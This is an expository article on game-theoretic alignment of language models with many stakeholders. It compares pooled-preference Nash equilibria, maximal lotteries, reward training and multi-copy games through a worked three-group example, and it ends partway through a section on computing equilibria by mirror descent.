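# Nash equilibrium methods for aligning AI with many stakeholders, and how the choice of players changes the result

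## What is an equilibrium policy, and who are the players?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. For a language model, much of this work happens after the first round of training. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which one is better, and adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. When people disagree about which answer is better, the model cannot satisfy everyone. One family of proposals treats this disagreement as a mathematical game and trains the model towards a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

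A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences should affect how the system behaves. A player is whatever makes a choice and receives a payoff in the game. Stakeholders are often not the players. In several of the best-known versions, the players are models or scoring functions, and people are represented only indirectly. So when designers choose the players, they are also deciding how people are represented, before any training starts.

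### From preferences to a policy

A prompt is the text a user sends to the model, sometimes with the whole conversation so far, and a response is the text the model returns. For every prompt $x$, a policy assigns each possible response $y$ a probability, usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$. A language model is a policy, since the same prompt can produce different responses.

Alignment mostly uses data on pairwise preferences, which are collected by showing a person, called an annotator, two responses to one prompt and having them pick one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses $P(y \succ y')$ for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. If 65 of every 100 annotators prefer $y$, then $P(y \succ y') = 0.65$. This number doesn't show how strongly the 65 prefer $y$ or who they are.

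The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these comparisons into scores. A reward model gives each response a number $r(x,y)$, and developers fit the numbers under the Bradley–Terry assumption, which makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the gap in reward:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this model treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. If one annotator likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, the model treats their choices as imprecise measurements of the same quality.

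Developers then train the model to produce high-reward responses, with a brake. The brake is a charge for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before alignment. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which for one prompt reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

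The second term is the KL penalty, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives three responses a third each, a policy that always returns the same one of them has a divergence of $\log 3$, about 1.1.

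The penalty's weight, $\tau$, matters a good deal. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. The better one ends up about 1.1 times as likely as the other at $\tau = 1$, and about 148 times as likely at $\tau = 0.02$. When $\tau$ is small, the model can therefore become nearly certain to give a response that annotators only narrowly prefer. Many of the games proposed for alignment also include this penalty, which ties the outcome to a reference policy even if no stakeholder chose it.

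### The general form of the game

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A player may also randomise by giving each strategy a probability, which Nash calls a mixed strategy. For a fixed prompt, a language model's policy is a mixed strategy over responses, so the theory applies to language models with little adjustment.

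Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, build the multi-party version of alignment from the same parts. With $n$ players, the game is the list

$$(\Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_n;\; U_1, \dots, U_n)$$

in which $\Pi_i$ holds the choices open to player $i$, and $U_i$ is that player's payoff, which depends on what all the players choose. A combination of choices $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

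$$U_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \pi_i \in \Pi_i$$

Here $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the other players' choices. In a Nash equilibrium, no player $i$ could do better by switching to another choice while those stay fixed, and this must hold for all players at once. An equilibrium policy is a policy that such an equilibrium produces. In Cai and colleagues' notation, the choices in $\Pi_i$ are policies, but the same condition works if they are incentives or stated preferences.

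Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the strategies that would do better than that player's current mix. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one combination unchanged. In that combination, no player has a better strategy to shift towards, so it is an equilibrium.

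The equilibrium that is guaranteed to exist may be worse for every player than another outcome. In one of Nash's own examples, two players each choose between a and b. If both choose a, each gets 1, and if both choose b, each loses 1. If they differ, the one who chose b gets 10 and the other loses 10. Whatever the other player does, b gives a player a better result (10 against 1, or a loss of 1 against a loss of 10), so the only equilibrium has both choosing b. Both would be better off if both chose a, but neither can reach that outcome by changing only its own choice.

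### Equilibrium against a combined score

The same example shows that an equilibrium can differ from the outcome that maximises one combined score, which is the more familiar goal. The two payoffs add up to 2 when both players choose a, the highest total available, and to −2 at the equilibrium, the lowest.

Cai and colleagues call the combined-score approach "non-game". It combines the stakeholders' utilities into one function, $W(\pi) = F(U_1(\pi), \dots, U_n(\pi))$, such as an average, and a single optimiser then searches for the policy with the highest $W$, so no player responds to another. Using pairwise comparisons does not by itself make a method a game. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains directly on comparisons, looks for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of a fixed opponent. Cai and colleagues also classify it as non-game because the opponent never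 adapts.

A combined score needs weights, which can be hard to see. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) examines systems in which a language model judges responses by scoring them on behalf of several stakeholders. The weights implicit in the judge's scores can shift from one call to the next, so the same response may score differently even though it serves each stakeholder as well as before. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, argue more generally that collapsing several objectives into one number may ignore the conflicts between them.

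These complaints are fair when the weights are hidden, but they are weaker as objections to weights in general, because the games have weights too. The two approaches do differ, but less than their terminology suggests. When a game's payoff is the share of people who prefer a response, each group counts in proportion to its size. In the game that Chen and colleagues propose, the user sets an importance weight for each objective, and they prove that the equilibrium also maximises a weighted score with some penalties added.

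### Zero-sum and general-sum games

The central game in this field is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), two policies answer the same prompt. The first policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response, and the second's is one minus that. The payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing which choices are best. This is the pooled preference game. Without a KL penalty, its equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a probability mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. With the penalty, payoffs are no longer linear in the probabilities, so Nash's theorem does not directly apply, but Munos and colleagues prove separately that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium.

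Two-player zero-sum games have a property Nash calls interchangeability. If one player's policy comes from one equilibrium and the other player's policy comes from a different equilibrium, the pair is also an equilibrium. We can therefore call a policy good without specifying which equilibrium it came from.

In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be another's loss, and equilibria can have different payoffs and need not be interchangeable. In another of Nash's examples, two players each choose a or b. Both gain 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b. Each player tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, with an average loss of 4.5 each. If one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both lose 10. In alignment, a general-sum game may therefore not determine the model's behaviour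 by itself. The starting point of the training run, or a choice by the developer, may decide among several equilibria that serve different people.

### Five roles for a stakeholder

The alignment literature contains at least five ways for a stakeholder to enter the picture.

- A voter contributes preferences to one shared payoff, as in Munos and colleagues' game, where the players are the two policies and no person is a player at all.
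- The owner of a separate policy has a model of its own in the game, which is one way to read the version in which Wu and colleagues pair each policy with its own reward model.
- A principal offers incentives to a single shared model while other principals do the same, an arrangement that economists call a common-agency game and that Chen and colleagues apply to language models.
- A party to a bargain has a fallback, the utility it receives if there is no agreement, which *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes part of the definition of the problem.
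- A reporter chooses what preferences to state, honestly or not, in order to sway the final policy, as the labelers do in the model that Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse.

The roles can overlap. In work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, labelers supply preferences to a common pool, much as voters do, and also decide which preferences to supply.

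Treating the players in all of these games as people takes some interpretation. Chen and colleagues' principals are alignment objectives, each with a reward model. Wu and colleagues suggest that separate reward models could come from annotators with different criteria, but they also mention models for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and conciseness, and their experiments use three off-the-shelf reward models. To read either game as a contest among stakeholders, someone has to decide which group each reward model represents. A group without a reward model then has no player, and the equilibrium condition does not take its preferences into account.

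The equilibrium's guarantee also depends on the stakeholders' role. When each stakeholder is a player, the guarantee applies to each of them, because none can gain by changing its own choice alone. When stakeholders are voters, the guarantee is only that no rival policy wins more than half of the comparisons across the population. Suppose 90% of people have the same favourite response and the other 10% rank it last. A policy that always gives that response meets this condition, even though the 10% get their last choice every time.

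### Two ideas with Nash's name

"Nash" in the title of an alignment paper can refer to the Nash equilibrium or to the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they get without agreement. The equilibrium belongs to non-cooperative game theory, where Nash assumes that each participant acts independently. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* places the bargaining problem in cooperative game theory, where players can communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces.

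*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the bargaining solution as one way to combine several objectives into a single number, and Cai and colleagues also list bargaining methods under non-game alignment. On this view, the bargaining solution is closer to a combined score than to an equilibrium. A method can reach an equilibrium without reaching a bargaining solution, or the reverse. In Nash's example, the players who each lose 1 are in equilibrium, though no sensible bargain would leave them with that outcome.

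### The three-group example

A small example keeps the preferences fixed and changes only the players. It has one prompt, three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and a population divided into three groups. Where strength of preference matters, a favourite is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0.

| Group | Share of population | First choice (1) | Second choice (0.5) | Last choice (0) |
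|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 40% | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| G2 | 35% | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_1$ |
| G3 | 25% | $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |

For example, the prompt could be a heated political question, with $y_1$ a blunt answer, $y_2$ a balanced summary and $y_3$ a polite refusal. G3 wants the model to stay out of politics but, if it must answer, prefers that it answer bluntly.

Adding up the groups gives the pairwise results. The margin is the share who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second.

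| Comparison | Groups that prefer the first | Share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ against $y_2$ | G1 and G3 | 65% | 30 points |
| $y_2$ against $y_3$ | G1 and G2 | 75% | 50 points |
| $y_3$ against $y_1$ | G2 and G3 | 60% | 20 points |

Each group ranks the responses consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response in a majority comparison, so whichever response the model gives, most people would prefer another. Munos and colleagues use a similar case with three types of people, each close to a third of the population. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The groups here differ more in size, so changing the players can have a more visible effect.

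No Bradley–Terry reward model can reproduce these results, because it would have to score $y_1$ above $y_2$, $y_2$ above $y_3$, and $y_3$ above $y_1$. A 65% win rate for $y_1$ over $y_2$ implies a reward gap of about 0.62, and a 75% win rate for $y_2$ over $y_3$ implies a gap of about 1.10. Together, these gaps predict that $y_1$ beats $y_3$ about 85% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%.

The values 1, 0.5 and 0 are an extra assumption that the pairwise shares cannot confirm. If G2 found its second choice almost as good as its first, every percentage in the second table would stay the same. Treating a favourite as worth the same to each group is a further assumption. Nash equilibrium does not need it, because the condition only compares a player's payoff with that same player's alternatives. We can use these values to calculate what any policy gives each group. For example, a policy that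 picks among the three responses with equal probability gives every group 0.5.

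## What does the equilibrium choose when all preferences are pooled?

The simplest way to turn disagreement into a game is to put everyone's comparisons into one pool. In the pooled preference game, the three groups of the example enter only as weights in the payoff:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = 0.40\,P_1(\pi \succ \pi') + 0.35\,P_2(\pi \succ \pi') + 0.25\,P_3(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P_g(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a member of group $g$ prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. Two populations with the same pairwise shares produce the same game, even if their groups differ.

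### A policy that no rival beats

Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Both players have the same options and the same payoff rule, and any policy wins half of its comparisons with a copy of itself, counting a tie as half a win. If both players use an equilibrium policy $\pi^*$, each therefore gets 0.5, and neither can get more by switching. This means $\pi^*$ wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, including one designed with full knowledge of $\pi^*$. No policy can guarantee more than half, because it wins only half against its own copy.

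*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of game and calls its solution the Minimax Winner. Its method draws several responses from one policy and rewards each by the proportion of the others it beats. It therefore does not need a reward model or a separately trained opponent.

This equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. The rule replaces each share with the margin, which is twice the share minus one. This doubles every payoff and subtracts a constant, so the best choices stay the same. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection explicit and recommends the rule for alignment. Each prompt is like an election with the possible responses as candidates, and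 the model draws the winner at random using the lottery's probabilities. For a short list of responses, linear programming finds the exact probabilities quickly, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes.

This rule can also be justified from first principles. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two conditions. The first is population-consistency: if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, their union should choose it too. The second is composition-consistency, which requires, roughly, that replacing one candidate with a cluster of similar ones leaves the other candidates' probabilities unchanged. The proof describes an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each set of preferences, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends it to finite numbers of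 voters. The second condition is of limited help for language models because they often produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact duplicates of a response have no effect, but near-duplicates can change the lottery, however close the copy.

### Solving the three-group example

The margins in the example are 0.30 for $y_1$ over $y_2$, 0.50 for $y_2$ over $y_3$, and 0.20 for $y_3$ over $y_1$. Let a policy give the three responses probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. A rival that always gives the same response has one of these average margins against it:

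$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{always } y_1:&\quad 0.30\,p_2 - 0.20\,p_3\\
\text{always } y_2:&\quad 0.50\,p_3 - 0.30\,p_1\\
\text{always } y_3:&\quad 0.20\,p_1 - 0.50\,p_2
\end{aligned}
$$

At the equilibrium all three are zero. The first line gives $p_3 = 1.5\,p_2$, and the third gives $p_1 = 2.5\,p_2$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is $(0.50, 0.20, 0.30)$. The win rates confirm that no response gains against this mix:

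| Rival always gives | Against $y_1$ (50%) | Against $y_2$ (20%) | Against $y_3$ (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| $y_2$ | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $y_3$ | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A rival that mixes the three responses also averages 0.50.

In this solution, each response's probability equals the margin between the other two responses. For $y_2$, that margin is one minus twice G1's share of the population, so its probability doesn't depend on the size of G2, the group that likes it best. Suppose 5% of the population moves from G3 to G2, making the groups 40%, 40% and 20%. The equilibrium becomes $(0.60, 0.20, 0.20)$. G2's favourite is no more likely than before and its second choice is less likely, so G2's value falls from 0.35 to 0.30 on the example's scale, even though G2 has grown.

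### The response with the best average record

Standard reward training picks a different response. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

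If every pair is compared equally often, the average win rates are 0.525 for $y_1$, 0.55 for $y_2$ and 0.425 for $y_3$. The response with the highest win rate, $y_2$, has the lowest probability in the equilibrium. The fitted rewards are about 0.07, 0.13 and −0.20, so $y_2$ is only slightly ahead of $y_1$. But with a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of $\tau = 0.02$, the trained model gives $y_2$ about 97% of the time.

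| Policy | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | G1 | G2 | G3 | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled equilibrium | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Best average win rate | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Equal chances | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The equilibrium keeps G3 from getting its last choice every time, but this makes G2 worse off. Although G2 is the second-largest group, it does worse than it would if one of the three responses were picked at random.

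The average win rate also has a weakness, since it depends on how often each response appears in the developer's comparison data. Suppose the data draw on $y_1$ and $y_2$ 40% of the time each and on $y_3$ only 20% of the time. If a response's comparison with itself counts as a half, the scores become 0.54, 0.49 and 0.44, and $y_1$ wins instead. The pooled equilibrium stays the same because it uses each pairwise share separately. Munos and colleagues count this among the main advantages of their approach.

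A KL penalty brings the two answers closer together. With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium of the penalised game moves to about 44%, 32% and 24% at $\tau = 0.1$, and to 34.0%, 34.3% and 31.7% at $\tau = 1$, making $y_2$ the most likely response. A strong penalty keeps both copies close to the reference policy, so a response gains probability mainly by beating the reference policy's responses, and $y_2$ beats those most often. The strength of the penalty, a training setting that no stakeholder chose, therefore partly determines which group's favourite is most likely.

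### What a bare majority gets

The example has no Condorcet winner. When one exists, the equilibrium puts all its probability on it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this property, Condorcet consistency, as a reason to adopt the rule.

When all preferences are pooled, the equilibrium can completely ignore what a minority wants. Suppose 51% of people share one favourite response, and the other 49% share a different favourite and rank the majority's last. If a policy gives the minority's favourite 49% of the time and the majority's the rest of the time, a rival that always gives the majority's favourite will beat it. The rival wins 51% of the comparisons in which the two responses differ and draws the rest, so it comes out ahead overall. The same argument rules out giving the minority's favourite even 1% of the time, so the only equilibrium policy is to always give the majority's favourite.

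Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than reward training does and that it changes smoothly as the population changes. They support this with an example population of three nearly equal types. Reward training always gives one response when the first type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives another when it is slightly more common. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time.

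The equilibrium changes smoothly only while the cycle lasts. If the three groups in the example were 49%, 30% and 21% of the population, the equilibrium would be $(0.58, 0.02, 0.40)$. At 51%, 29% and 20%, $y_1$ beats both other responses and its probability jumps from 58% to 100%. When a group's share is this close to half, a small error in sampling annotators, or leaving out a small group, can determine whether one response gets all the probability.

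Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the majority property with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so reward training favours red, even though three of the five put blue first. Without green, which is nobody's favourite, blue would win by three votes to two. They regard the switch as a failure of reward training, and it is awkward for an unpopular option to decide the result. But red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people rank blue last. If first, second and last choices score 1, 0.5 and 0, red averages 0.7 and blue 0.6. Whether a method should return blue depends on how much weight the majority's first choice deserves, which the majority property doesn't determine.

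### Smith consistency and preference matching

Smith consistency extends Condorcet consistency to cases without a single winner. It requires a method to return only responses from the Smith set, which is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. In the three-group example, the Smith set contains all three responses, and adding a fourth that everyone ranked last would not change it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) showed that the equilibrium of the pooled game is Smith consistent, assuming that no comparison is an exact tie. It also showed that the equilibrium mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

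Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how far these properties depend on using raw shares as the payoff. They replace the share $t$ with $\Psi(t)$ for some function $\Psi$. The game is Condorcet consistent exactly when a majority win pays at least as much as a tie and a majority loss pays strictly less. For continuous functions, Smith consistency also requires wins and losses to balance:

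$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12)$$

Many payoffs pass this test, including the log-odds, $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which changes the three-group solution to about 52%, 19% and 29%. Shi and colleagues take this variety as a sign of robustness, since a learned preference model with inaccurate percentages still leads to the Condorcet winner if it gets the direction of every majority right. But the probabilities within a cycle can still change a good deal. A payoff that recorded only which response won each majority comparison would give each response in the example a probability of one third, whatever the group sizes, as long as no group exceeded half. A learned model can also easily get the direction of a majority wrong when the vote is close to 51–49.

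Preference matching is a more demanding standard of diversity, which requires the model's output to match a target policy that reflects the full spread of preferences. When a Bradley–Terry model describes the population, the usual target gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. With two responses and a 60–40 split, the model should give the first 60% of the time, but the pooled equilibrium gives it 100% of the time. Every Condorcet-consistent payoff conflicts with preference matching in this way, because under Bradley–Terry the response with the highest reward beats all the others, so the equilibrium always chooses it.

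Shi and colleagues prove that giving up Condorcet consistency doesn't help. No smooth, learnable payoff built from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the target. A calculation with three responses shows where the difficulty lies. Let the target probabilities be proportional to $a$, $b$ and $c$, so that the first response beats the second with probability $a/(a+b)$. If the target is to be the only equilibrium, the opposing player must do equally well with all three responses. Set $\Psi(\tfrac12)=0$, which changes nothing, and write $h(u,v) = u\,\Psi\!\left(\frac{u}{u+v}\right)$. For the opponent's first two responses to do equally well, we need

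$$h(b,a) - h(a,b) = h(c,b) - h(c,a)$$

The left side doesn't contain $c$, so the right side must stay the same however popular the third response is. This is possible only if $h(u,v)$ has the form $g(u) - g(v)$. Substituting that back gives $2(g(b)-g(a)) = g(a)-g(b)$, so $g$ is constant and the payoff is always zero. Every policy is then an equilibrium, so being an equilibrium no longer distinguishes the target policy from any other. This happens because a pairwise payoff depends on two responses at a time, while the right probability for each response depends on all of them.

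### How much average welfare can be lost

Majority comparisons don't account for how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose G2 values $y_2$ at 1 and the other responses near 0, while G1 and G3 value every response near 0. If everyone reports the same rankings as before, the pairwise shares and the equilibrium don't change. Always giving $y_2$ would yield an average value of about 0.35 across the population, but the equilibrium gives $y_2$ only 20% of the time and yields about 0.07.

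*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the example with the original values, this ratio is 0.55 divided by 0.50, or 1.1.

The bounds assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The parameter $\beta$ is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utilities. People who hardly care therefore choose almost at random and their votes nearly cancel out, so the pooled data retain some information about how strongly people care. The extreme case above, in which nearly indifferent people vote as consistently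 as anyone else, corresponds to a very large $\beta$.

For the pooled equilibrium, the distortion is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 at $\beta = 5$, and it approaches $\beta/2$ as $\beta$ grows. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short version of the proof. If a user has utility $u$ for the policy's response and $v$ for the response of the best possible policy, the expected margin between them satisfies

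$$2\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - 1 \;\le\; 2\beta\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac14,\quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

The constants $L$ and $\ell$ are the slopes of straight lines that bound the curve $\sigma$. The left side, averaged over users, can't be negative because no rival beats the equilibrium on average. So $L$ times the equilibrium's average utility is at least $\ell$ times the best possible average, which means the best possible average is at most $L/\ell$ times the equilibrium's.

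When each person contributes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than the pooled equilibrium. Reward training does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about $\beta$ and at most of order $\beta^2$. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$, and it can be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are sampled in a correlated way. The equilibrium keeps its guarantee under a KL limit, but only relative to the best policy within the same distance of the reference policy, so the guarantee is of little use if the reference policy almost never produces what people want.

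The analysis also assumes unlimited comparisons, a model flexible enough to treat each prompt separately, and annotators drawn at random from the user population, so it doesn't cover biased samples. It concerns the average, which can be high even when one group fares badly. In the example, always giving $y_2$ produces the highest average but leaves G3 with nothing.

Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups by letting the policy respond differently to users depending on which named groups they belong to. The groups may overlap, and the same distortion bound holds for all of them at once. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08,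 compared with 1.28 for the pooled equilibrium. The method is useful when a system has information about its users' groups and can serve users separately, but a group that wasn't named in advance has no guarantee of its own.

### More copies, and users who choose

So far each user has seen one response. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies a model that instead draws $k$ responses and lets each user pick their favorite. The model wins a comparison if the user likes any of the $k$ responses at least as much as a rival's single response.

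Drawing extra responses from the pooled equilibrium can add nothing new. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the equilibrium always gives the majority's favourite, so ten draws produce ten identical responses. Against a rival that always gives the minority's favourite, it wins 51% of the time for any number of draws $k$.

Cai and Zheng's remedy is a game with $k+1$ copies of the policy. Each copy draws one response, and its payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers that response to all $k$ others. A copy gets no payoff for repeating another's response, so it can do better by serving users whom the others miss. With $k=1$, this is the original two-player game.

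To see why the guarantee holds, suppose all $k+1$ copies use the same equilibrium policy. At most one response can be a user's strict favourite, and each copy is equally likely to produce it, so each copy's payoff is at most $1/(k+1)$. In equilibrium, a rival that replaces one copy cannot do better, so it beats the other $k$ responses at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. Those $k$ responses therefore win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time, which is two thirds for two responses and 80% for four. No method can guarantee more in general, because if users are indifferent among all responses and pick at random, $k$ responses win exactly $k/(k+1)$ of the time against one.

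The difference for minorities is large. If a population splits 90–10 between two favourites and each user sees four draws, the symmetric equilibrium gives the minority's favourite in about 37% of draws. A minority user then has an 84% chance of seeing their favourite at least once, compared with 98% for a majority user. In the three-group example with two draws, a symmetric equilibrium of the three-copy game is much closer to the groups' sizes than the two-copy equilibrium is. The values below are for the better of the two responses each user sees.

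| Policy, drawn twice | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-copy equilibrium | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Three-copy equilibrium | 38%, 34%, 28% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

G2 gains the most, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups shrinks from 0.27 to 0.09. The stakeholders' preferences are unchanged; the gain comes from adding a copy of the policy and rewarding each copy for beating all the others at once. This payoff rule is essential. Wu and colleagues' multiplayer game also adds policies, but it rewards each one for its average win rate against each of the others. Cai and Zheng note that when all the players in that game are alike, the two-player equilibrium policy is still a solution, so the extra players bring no theoretical advantage.

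The guarantee depends on users, or an automated selector acting for them, reliably finding the best response in the set. Many people won't want to read four answers to one question, and a selector can make mistakes. A policy trained for many draws also has a weaker guarantee when a user sees only one. With a single draw, a policy trained for $k=4$ has a guaranteed win rate of 20%, compared with 50% for the pooled equilibrium. Cai and Zheng have not yet tested the method on language models.

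The game can also have equilibria in which the copies behave differently, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. In one of Cai and Zheng's examples, three copies choose between responses A and B, and every user prefers A. It is an equilibrium for all three copies to give A, but also for two to give A and the third to give B. The third copy earns nothing by giving B, but it would also earn nothing by switching to A, because the others already provide it. A developer who deployed the third copy would give every user the response they like less. Training a single model to play all the roles avoids this by keeping the copies identical.

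## How is an equilibrium policy computed?

The equilibrium of the three-group example took a few lines of algebra. For a longer list of responses, a linear program does the same job. This standard technique maximises a quantity under linear constraints, and here it looks for the probabilities that make the policy's worst win rate $v$ as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi,\,v}\; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ y') \ge v \;\text{ for every } y', \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1,\quad \pi(y)\ge 0$$

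Each constraint covers a rival that always gives the same response $y'$. No separate constraints are needed for mixed rivals, because the win rate against a mixed rival is an average of the win rates against its responses. For the three groups, the program has three constraints of this kind and returns the same mix as the algebra.

Language models have far too many possible responses to list in a payoff table. They build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Each prompt also has its own payoff table. Training methods therefore work from samples.

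### Self-play by mirror descent

One simple idea is to find the best reply to the current policy, adopt it and repeat. In the example this never settles. The best reply to equal probabilities is always $y_2$. The best reply to that is always $y_1$, then always $y_3$, and then $y_2$ again. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, reject this greedy rule as unstable and use mirror descent, which takes smaller steps. One round has four parts:

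1. Draw responses to each prompt from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Ask annotators, or a model trained to predict their choices, which responses are better.
3. Raise the probability of responses that win more often than average and lower the rest, with a charge for moving far from $\pi_t$.
4. Make the new policy the opponent and start again.

If the charge is a KL divergence from $\pi_t$, the best new policy has a simple form, the multiplicative update:

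$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}}{Z_t}$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the current policy, and $\eta$ is the step size. The normalising constant $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The procedure trains only one model because both players in the game face the same problem, so one policy can play both sides. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that not having to train a second policy is a large advantage when each policy has billions of parameters.

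The first step in the three-group example, from equal probabilities and with $\eta = 1$, looks like this:

| Response | Start | Win rate against the start | After one step | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 33.3% | 0.517 | 33.9% | 50% |
| $y_2$ | 33.3% | 0.533 | 34.4% | 20% |
| $y_3$ | 33.3% | 0.450 | 31.7% | 30% |

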